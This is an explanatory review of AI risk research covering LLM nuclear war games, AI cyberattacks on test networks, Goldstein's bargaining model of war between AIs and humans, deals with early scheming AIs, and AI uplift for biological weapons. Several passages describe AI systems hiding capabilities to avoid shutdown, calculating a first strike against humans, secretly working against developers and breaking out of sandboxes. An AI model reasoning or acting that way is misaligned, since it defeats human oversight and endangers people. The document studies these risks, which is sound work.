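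*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The countries fought over borders, scarce resources or the survival of their governments. Each model chose its moves from options ranging from surrender and diplomatic protest to full nuclear war, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026).

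Reports differ on the main result. King's College London, where Payne works, says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the 21 games (20 games), while Tech Newsday says at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one for the battlefield) in 95%. Payne's own summary, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, supports Tech Newsday's version. It says the models used tactical weapons in nearly all the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in three-quarters of them.

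The models also signalled intentions that they did not follow, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. They were deceiving an opponent in a contest, as human leaders also do. A model that fires a nuclear weapon while playing a president has not disobeyed anyone either. The games therefore test a model's judgement when somebody puts it in charge, but provide almost no evidence about whether it would act against its operators.

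Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The numbers should be treated with care, because a model that knows its cities are fictional loses nothing when they are destroyed, and a menu with many nuclear options encourages a player to choose one. To separate the effect of the models from that of the game, researchers would have to change the menu and the wording, and have people play the same games. An expert quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) suggested that AI models may not understand stakes as humans do. If so, better instructions might not help much.

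The games are probably most useful for predicting how a model would behave as an adviser. An officer who asks a language model what to do in a crisis gives it a written description and a set of options, which is nearly all that the models in Payne's games had. A model may not be more careful in a real crisis, because it may think the crisis is an exercise. Mythos 5 mistook real computers for part of an exercise, and armed forces spend much of their time on exercises that they make as realistic as they can.

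### Outsiders who take over the weapons

An outsider needs access to the network that commands the weapons or to the software installed on them. Few people used to have the skills to break in, but AI is making those skills easier to obtain.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. In December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the target part of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

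Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Nobody was defending the network, one important protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. A military command network should have such a team, and may have no connection to the internet. But each attempt cost $168, so an attacker could make a thousand attempts for $168,000.

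The victim may not know who the outsider is. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that an AI-assisted attack disabled online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and that on the fifth day the government had still not said who was responsible. An army that found an AI agent in its command network would have the same problem, because an enemy might have sent the agent, or the agent might have entered the network while working on something else, as the Hugging Face agents did. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

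### Military agents that spread by themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that cyber agents that plan and carry out attacks by themselves deserve more concern than killer robots. They compare a robot tank that escapes human control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A cyber agent needs neither, and it can copy itself to other computers.

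They also think governments will hurry to build such agents. Threatening to cut off a country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful deterrent. A small state without nuclear weapons might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Both uses push states to field the agents before fully testing them, and both target services that civilians need to live.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the weakest capability was deciding what to do once inside a network. The Zero Energy results suggest that AI has since become much better at working through an unfamiliar network without help, although AISI had given the models a narrow goal.

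An agent would probably find it harder to copy itself than the paper implies. The most capable models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which a waterworks' office computer does not have. The agent could keep running on its owner's servers, but then the owner could switch it off. The danger grows if smaller models become good enough, or if the agent can break into a large data centre and hide there. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents out of the hands of rogue groups, developing AI that can fight them, and giving vital services a manual backup. A manual backup, such as valves that waterworks staff can open by hand, keeps the service running whoever sent the agent and whatever its goal.

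### Why war could make all this worse

In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that civil wars, proxy wars and other wars that are not between great powers could increase the danger from misaligned AI in three ways.

An army that is losing may deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly, because waiting seems more dangerous. A government that has lost many of its officials and officers may let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, which gives a misaligned system more information and power than it would get in peacetime. In wartime, people may also find it harder to notice a failure, work out its cause and step in. For example, if an ammunition depot explodes, people are likely to suspect an enemy attack before they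 suspect the software that decided how to store the shells.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not try to quantify it. All of it depends on weaker states and armed groups obtaining very capable AI. They also point out that armies value reliable weapons, that AI might assist officials without replacing them, and that AI could help people monitor other systems.

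Armies seem to insist more strongly on reliability when mistakes hurt their own side. The US military sidelined the Patriot after it hit friendly aircraft, while Russia keeps using the V2U despite the civilian casualties. These are only two cases, and the armies differ in many other ways, but a commander whose own troops are dying from a fault has a strong reason to find it. A fault that kills people on the other side, or that looks like enemy action, may go unfixed for as long as the war lasts.

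## Whether a conflict of aims would lead to war

An AI system that wanted something people would not give it might still decide not to fight. Most disputes between people end without violence, because fighting harms both sides and either might lose. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) examines whether the same reasons would keep people and AI systems from fighting. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks there is a significant chance that they would not. He considers AI systems that have aims in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. He assumes that both sides act rationally, so the wars he describes don't depend on hatred or stupidity.

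### Why a deal should beat a war

Goldstein starts from a puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so whatever division of land or power a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand.

Suppose humans and AIs are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take everything. Humans would win with probability $p$. The war would cost humans $h$ and the AIs $a$. On average, then, war gives humans $p - h$, and they should prefer any larger share. It gives the AIs $1 - p - a$, so they should prefer any deal that leaves humans with less than $p + a$. Both sides do better than war if the human share lies between

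$$p - h \quad \text{and} \quad p + a$$

With $p = 0.7$, $h = 0.15$ and $a = 0.10$, the humans' share in these deals runs from 55% to 80%. If humans took 60%, for example, the AIs would keep 40%, twice the 20% they could expect from fighting. The range is 25 percentage points wide, which is the share the war would destroy. A stronger army on either side would shift the range but not eliminate it.

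Rational opponents with incompatible aims would go to war only if something also prevented them from finding a deal or from trusting each other to keep it.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Now suppose that humans put their chance of winning at 0.8, while the AIs put the humans' chance at 0.4. Humans will demand at least 0.65 and the AIs will concede at most 0.50, so no deal is possible. When both sides are optimistic, this happens if the gap between their estimates, here 0.4, exceeds their combined losses from fighting, here 0.25. If each side would lose 0.25 by fighting instead, humans would settle for 0.55 and the AIs would concede up to 0.65, so they could make peace without agreeing on who would win.

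Goldstein expects large disagreements about the chance of victory, because nobody has fought such a war before and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI system is to win one. AI systems may also weigh evidence differently from people, and officials who regard AI as a docile tool may think humans are certain to win.

Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so a disagreement lasts only if one side knows something and has a reason to hide it. For example, an AI system might know of a flaw in the army's drones that would let it seize them. If it demonstrates the flaw, engineers will fix it, but if it only claims to know of one, people may not believe it, because a weak system could make the same claim.

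Making either side more intelligent would not necessarily prevent war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such bargaining failures come from the incentive to keep secrets, so more capable AI may not solve them by default. Many negotiations succeed, but Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

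### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on every number can still go to war if one of them expects to become much stronger. Suppose the human chance of winning is 0.7 this year and will fall to 0.3 next year for good. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.55 a year from then on. If they keep the peace, the AIs might offer them everything this year, but from next year the AIs will concede at most $0.3 + 0.10 = 0.40$. Suppose also that humans value each year's share at 0.9 times the share of the year before. Their choice is then

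$$\text{fight now: } \frac{0.55}{1 - 0.9} = 5.5 \qquad \text{keep the peace: } 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.40}{1 - 0.9} = 4.6$$

Humans strike first, even though the AIs offered everything they could for the first year. The figure of 0.40 is also generous, because in Fearon's version the rising side later takes all it can without provoking a war. That would leave humans with 0.15 a year and make peace worth only 2.35.

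A better deal would give humans 60% every year, worth 6.0 to them and 4.0 to the AIs, who can expect only 2.0 from a war now. But from next year the AIs could expect 0.6 a year from fighting, compared with 0.4 from the deal, so they would gain by breaking it. Humans can see this in advance, so they cannot trust the AIs' promise to keep the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

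Whether humans would attack depends on how far and how fast their chance of winning falls. If it fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth as much as 6.4, and humans would have no reason to attack. If it fell to 0.3 over three years instead of one, and the AIs gave up everything until then, peace could be worth about 5.6, just enough to prevent the war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. Goldstein thinks AI is likely to produce such shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and AI systems may help improve their successors.

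An AI system that can do this arithmetic can calculate that humans are about to attack. If it waits, its expected payoff is 0.2 a year. If a surprise attack would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.45, attacking first raises that payoff to 0.35.

An advantage that large could cause a war even if neither side were growing. Suppose striking first adds 0.15 to a side's chance of winning. Humans could then expect $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$ from a surprise attack, so they would attack unless a deal gave them at least that much. The AIs could expect $0.45 - 0.10 = 0.35$, so they would attack if they had to give humans more than 0.65, and no deal would satisfy both sides. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in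 peace with the same weapons before that July. Surprise might be a greater advantage in a war that begins with one side seizing the other's drones than it was in 1914.

A rising AI system may have good reason not to attack early. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising powers avoid war, because they only have to wait to become stronger. An AI system would therefore have a reason to strike early mainly if it expected humans to attack before it had finished growing. It might also hide its growth, or give up some of its new strength so that humans had less to fear. Fearon notes that giving up strength can be in a rising power's own interest.

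Humans also have an option that Sparta lacked when it feared the growth of Athens. They build the AI systems that threaten to overtake them, so they can decline to train the next model, which would do much less damage than fighting the current one. But a government that stops its own companies can't be sure that its rivals will stop theirs.

### Keeping a war limited

If a war did begin, both sides might still want to spare something. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to choose it too.

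Human enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how they use focal points, which are obvious lines that each side expects the other to notice, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Such limits hold best when a side that breaks one can expect retaliation in kind. For example, a country has a reason to spare its enemy's cities if its own cities could be attacked in return.

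An AI side might have no cities or civilians, so humans could not offer to spare them in exchange for the same restraint. Its computers might be in human cities, where an army could not bomb them without killing its own population. The imbalance is clearest with disease, which two human armies can both refrain from using because both would suffer. Disease would not harm an AI system, so humans could not use it to retaliate. The AI system might still refrain for a time because it needed human workers.

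Fearon is sceptical of this type of explanation, because two sides that both want a limited war can tell each other so. That is a reasonable answer to Goldstein's game, in which holding back is best if the other side does too. But it doesn't work for a weapon that can hurt only one side, such as disease in a war between AIs and humans. The AIs might gain from using it whether or not humans held back, and then talking would achieve little.

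People could threaten something else that the AIs value. Goldstein takes up an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a public "price list" for acts of war, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. This would deter an AI system only if people could find and destroy the cluster and the system minded losing it, which it might not if it had copied itself elsewhere.

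### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes better ways to measure what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and a place for them in democratic politics.

Measurement should reduce disagreement about who would win. It would not address the power shift in the example, where humans attacked because they knew exactly what was coming. Powell gives the parallel of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. However, Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive wars require uncertainty, because if everyone could see an arms build-up from the start, the threat of attack would deter it. With AI, the threat would have to deter the companies and governments building the systems, as well as the systems themselves.

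Limits on growth address the power shift directly, since a slower change leaves more time to reach a deal. But they may make measurements of AI capability less reliable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if people will stop any system they find highly capable, and hiding abilities is easy enough, every capable system has a reason to seem weak. That includes systems that share people's aims, as long as they value continuing to exist. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to stop a system on capability alone, and suggests also tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people.

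Political inclusion could mean citizenship for AI systems in existing countries or a democratic state of their own. Goldstein suggests that they could have territory, perhaps Antarctica, which would at least give both sides a border to respect. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That finding comes from human countries and may not apply to AI systems, which could copy themselves to gain votes. Giving AI systems a state would also make them more powerful, and such shifts in power are what create the risk of war in the first place.

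A more modest proposal is to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they and humans both profit from trade and would lose that profit in a war. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein develop this proposal at length in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives a simple example of why a hostile system might trade.

The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical AI system that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc, which it can buy or steal. People will punish a theft if the punishment costs them less than the theft did. If they lose zinc worth 10 and can punish the system at a cost of 6, the threat is credible and the system does better to buy the zinc. If the zinc is worth only 5, they won't punish the theft, and a patient system might steal that amount many times. The argument also fails once the system is strong enough to escape punishment.

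### Who would be bargaining, and over what

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker. A reader of the LessWrong post *Will AI and humanity go to war?* objected that neither humans nor AIs are likely to be so united. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. He suggests in his paper that AI systems might reach that point in stages, beginning with strikes against the companies that use them, then pooling money and forming their own police force. He also thinks that a civil war inside a weak state could start with much less organisation.

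Disunity on either side could make war more or less likely. Goldstein recommends building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they struggle to combine against people. But a divided AI side would have no one who could make peace on behalf of all the systems and enforce it. The human side has the same problem, since a deal with the United States would not bind China, and either government might prefer to have the AI systems as allies against the other. Powell describes how factions within a country can cause fighting that a united country would avoid.

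The model also assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. An off-switch is hard to divide, because people either can turn a system off or they can't. Fearon argues that opponents can usually add money or other concessions, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. In the first example, a lottery that gave humans a 70% chance of keeping the off-switch would offer the same odds as a war, without the destruction. Powell accepts that such a bargain always exists, but sees a problem in enforcing it, because the loser has every reason to ignore the result. This problem is especially serious for an off-switch because, as Goldstein points out, whoever wins control of it also gains power in every later dispute.

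Fearon also assumes, less obviously, that both sides like a certain half at least as much as an even chance of everything. An AI system whose aim was worthless unless it controlled nearly all resources would reject the half and take the gamble, whereas one with modest wants would be easy to satisfy. Nobody knows which kind future systems would resemble. Another LessWrong reader doubted that anyone could negotiate with an AI at all, any more than with a hurricane.

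### If the powers are far from equal

Goldstein excludes AI systems much stronger than humanity, on the grounds that they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people who step on an anthill don't bargain with the ants. One reader of his post disputed that "human level" covers a wide range of abilities. If the range is narrow, AI systems might pass very quickly through the stage he analyses.

Under the formula, if humans had a 2% chance of winning and the AIs' losses from war would equal 1% of what was in dispute, the AIs would concede at most 3% of it. The two sides might well avoid a war, but only if humans accepted a settlement that gave them almost nothing.

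Mohseni's main criticism is that a peaceful deal can leave people worse off than if they had never built AI, because the deal only has to be better than what would happen without one. Earlier work on bargaining, including Goldstein's, compares peace with war, while Mohseni compares peace with life before AI. In his model, an AI system that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage. That leverage comes from the share of the system's output that depends on human help and the damage people could do if talks failed.

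Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and an AI system could produce 95% of its output without them. Their help is then worth 5%, so to secure the 10% they must also be able to threaten damage worth more than another 5%. Once the system no longer needs their help, they can bargain only with the threat. The threat also weakens over time if the system's output grows faster than the damage people can do. Trade would not make up the difference, so Mohseni thinks the rights Salib and Goldstein propose would support cooperation only while AI systems still gained enough from it.

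He assumes that AI will become independent of people and does not try to show it. Lee and Cotra disagree by decades about when that could happen. Mohseni also discusses a reply by Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI system that does not need people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the system wants nothing that people have. But a system that wants unlimited land and energy could ruin people by outbidding them, without open conflict.

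### Deals with weaker systems

If human leverage over AI systems fades with time, people should bargain early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return, the systems would reveal their aims and help guard against more dangerous successors. According to an author's summary of the post, a system strong enough to take over would probably refuse. A weak one has few alternatives, so it might accept much less.

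The reward offered to an AI system has to be large enough to make up for the risk that people won't deliver it. A system that would reveal itself for a guaranteed reward of 1 will want 10 if it thinks it has only a one in ten chance of receiving it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a lot of control over what an AI system sees and remembers, which makes it hard for the system to tell a real offer from another test. A developer that lies to its models in tests may therefore find it harder to make a deal with them later.

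*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check, so that the AI system doesn't have to trust a promise about the distant future. Longer deals would need someone to hold the payment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps" that could own property on behalf of AI systems. A court could confiscate an A-corp's assets if it misbehaved. Critics worry that this would give a patient, hostile system the resources it needs. *How to Count AIs* replies that such a system would look for resources anyway, in less visible ways.

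Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that whether AI models want anything remains an open question, though some researchers think deals only require that payment changes what the models do. It is also unclear whether a deal would be with one conversation, one model or a series of models. A commenter on the Redwood proposal suggested exploiting this uncertainty by varying the training data between generations, so that successive misaligned models would be less likely to share aims. A model that expects its successor to have different aims has less to gain by keeping quiet for the successor's benefit.

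## How far AI helps to make biological weapons

A hostile AI system, like an army or a terrorist group, would have to make a biological weapon before it could use disease against people. Very few people have ever made one.

### Why so few people have succeeded

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money, its own laboratories and trained scientists, tried several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and they failed. When it killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used a chemical weapon. Letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who had long worked at the army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and some of his colleagues dispute the finding.

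Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They told her that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. A bomb or a gun works better for almost any purpose. These drawbacks would matter much less to an AI system fighting all of humanity, because it would not need to aim the virus or vaccinate anyone.

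The other reason is that the weapons are hard for any attacker to make, mostly because instructions aren't enough. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that scientists published much of the relevant information decades ago. The instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that people pick up by practising under someone experienced. She compares biology to plumbing and surgery. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can reliably do something as basic as moving a small, exact amount of liquid from one container to another.

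The obstacle to making biological weapons was skill, since search engines had already made much of the information easy to find before chatbots existed. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it can replace that skill for people who lack it, and on whether an AI system could do the work without people.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the human side comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received no training beyond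 safety rules and a short course on using AI.

The participants worked on five tasks that stood in for parts of producing a virus. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

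So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

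The participants' partial progress suggests that AI helped a little. On the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The team also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

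Even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could carry out a real project, because the team had given them a working laboratory and separate tasks that didn't have to fit together. But a determined attacker might spend longer than eight weeks on the work and could study at home, which the trial did not allow.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes the view of many people that the result proved AI cannot teach hands-on skill. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models.

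The reanalysis concentrated on one task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group.

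If all 60 people who asked for materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who worked out the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis shows that wrong answers from the models caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on poor laboratory skills. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, also said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

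Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. Their prediction is reasonable, but better advice helps only if novices follow it correctly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it.

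Tests done on computers, without lab work, show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for difficult problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 17%. The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.

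On one widely used test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may be because the novices used older models, but much of it is probably because novices don't know what to ask, leave out important details, or overrule correct answers. People who learn to use AI well could therefore gain more than these novices did, even if the models didn't improve further. In Hong and colleagues' trial, however, the people who used AI the most did no better than the rest.

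### Newer models and more experienced users

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and such trials are slow. One of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He wants a similar trial at least every six months, and says the main shortage is of people who can organise one.

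The newest public trial, from November 2026, involved no laboratory work. The developer of a model called Beam gave novices five hours to write a plan, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), there were few participants, one result was an outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, meaning an advantage over what they could manage with other resources. The trial cannot establish this because it had no group without AI, though it can suggest that Beam adds little to the danger from Kimi K3.

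People with scientific training may be a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). That wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant to build a weapon, but they already had skills that novices lack, so a trial with novices gives little idea of how much AI could have helped them.

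A team of experts is also much harder to test. METR's author notes that experts are hard to recruit, that success is hard to define when the research is new, and that a study would need stricter oversight because its results could be dangerous. He thinks researchers should start trying out designs now.

### How developers rate their own systems

Without such trials, much of the public evidence on newer models comes from the companies that build them. Since July 2025 OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat. It did this as a precaution, without firm evidence that the models gave such help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out such help, according to the Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism. The novices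 who used AI in the trial had models from the same three companies, some released that spring and summer, and finished no more often than those without AI. A "High" rating does not mean that novices have been shown to succeed, though the precautions still make sense because developers need months to build safeguards and cannot wait for proof.

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon of either kind. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". It had given Claude Opus 5 the same rating in July.

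The margin below CB-2 seems to be shrinking. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it called its finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed its definition of the threshold for novel weapons in August, so ratings from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below CB-2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to plan a difficult research project with the model's help. One of the projects concerned viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The equivalent estimate for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report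 has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what result would show that a model had. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before a model crossed it.

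Outsiders have checked these ratings only in part. METR's agreement with Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.1 concerned automated AI research, not biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers of Mythos 5.2, but doesn't mention which of them, if any, tested biology. MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 using only Anthropic's published evidence. It noted that the company depends on labor-intensive tests, and found that the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold dated from May.

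Anthropic at least publishes enough for others to criticise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having run a trial with human participants. That trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, who spent up to two days on a written plan. Deloitte, an outside consultancy, graded the plans, but Anthropic decided what the result meant. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to pay for stronger safeguards and may lose customers to less cautious rivals, so independent checks matter even if everyone involved is honest.

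### Design tools and robot laboratories

The companies' ratings cover general models that work mainly with text. Biological design tools are separate AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures. In work first released in 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

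The researchers still did most of the work around the design. They set the goal, chose which designs to try, made them in a laboratory and tested them. Many designs failed, and the team could only find out which by testing them. The tests were quick and safe because the viruses were harmless to people. A design is also useless to someone who cannot make it, so these tools matter more for experts who want something new than for novices who want something known. However, these tools can be much smaller than the leading chatbots, so many more groups could build one, and safeguards on chatbots would not affect it.

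Robots could take over some of the laboratory work. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5 directed 36,000 experiments in a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a particular protein by 40%, as Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reported. The robots ran each batch of experiments, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. People built the laboratory, picked the problem, prepared the supplies and loaded the machines. The problem also suited the method, because the robots could repeat the same short procedure thousands of times and measure the result automatically.

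*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested was better than the median expert at writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did best on well-documented procedures and worse on a task that required new reasoning. Few laboratories seem to benefit yet. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 1% saw AI delivering value in hands-on laboratory work, compared with 54% in regulatory paperwork, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

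To make a biological weapon by itself, an AI system would need to control every stage of the work in such a laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining the materials, or doing unsupervised laboratory work to create a dangerous agent. Today's robot laboratories belong to organisations whose staff stock the machines, repair them and see what customers order, and any of these people could refuse to help. The attacker in *AI 2027* avoids this problem because robots already run much of the economy when it strikes. An AI that attacked before then could hire people or trick them into doing the work, but it would need to find people with the right skills or teach novices by text, which the 2025 models did badly.

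### How much protection is left

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for laboratory skill is a weak defence against biological weapons. They separate routine laboratory work, which a beginner can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. They think routine skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. On this reading, expert judgement is the last barrier, and it is weakening as AI gets better at providing that judgement.

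The 2025 trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the novices without AI managed the easiest core task, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But the other core tasks were harder than expected, and about 94% of all participants failed to complete the set in eight weeks with unlimited attempts.

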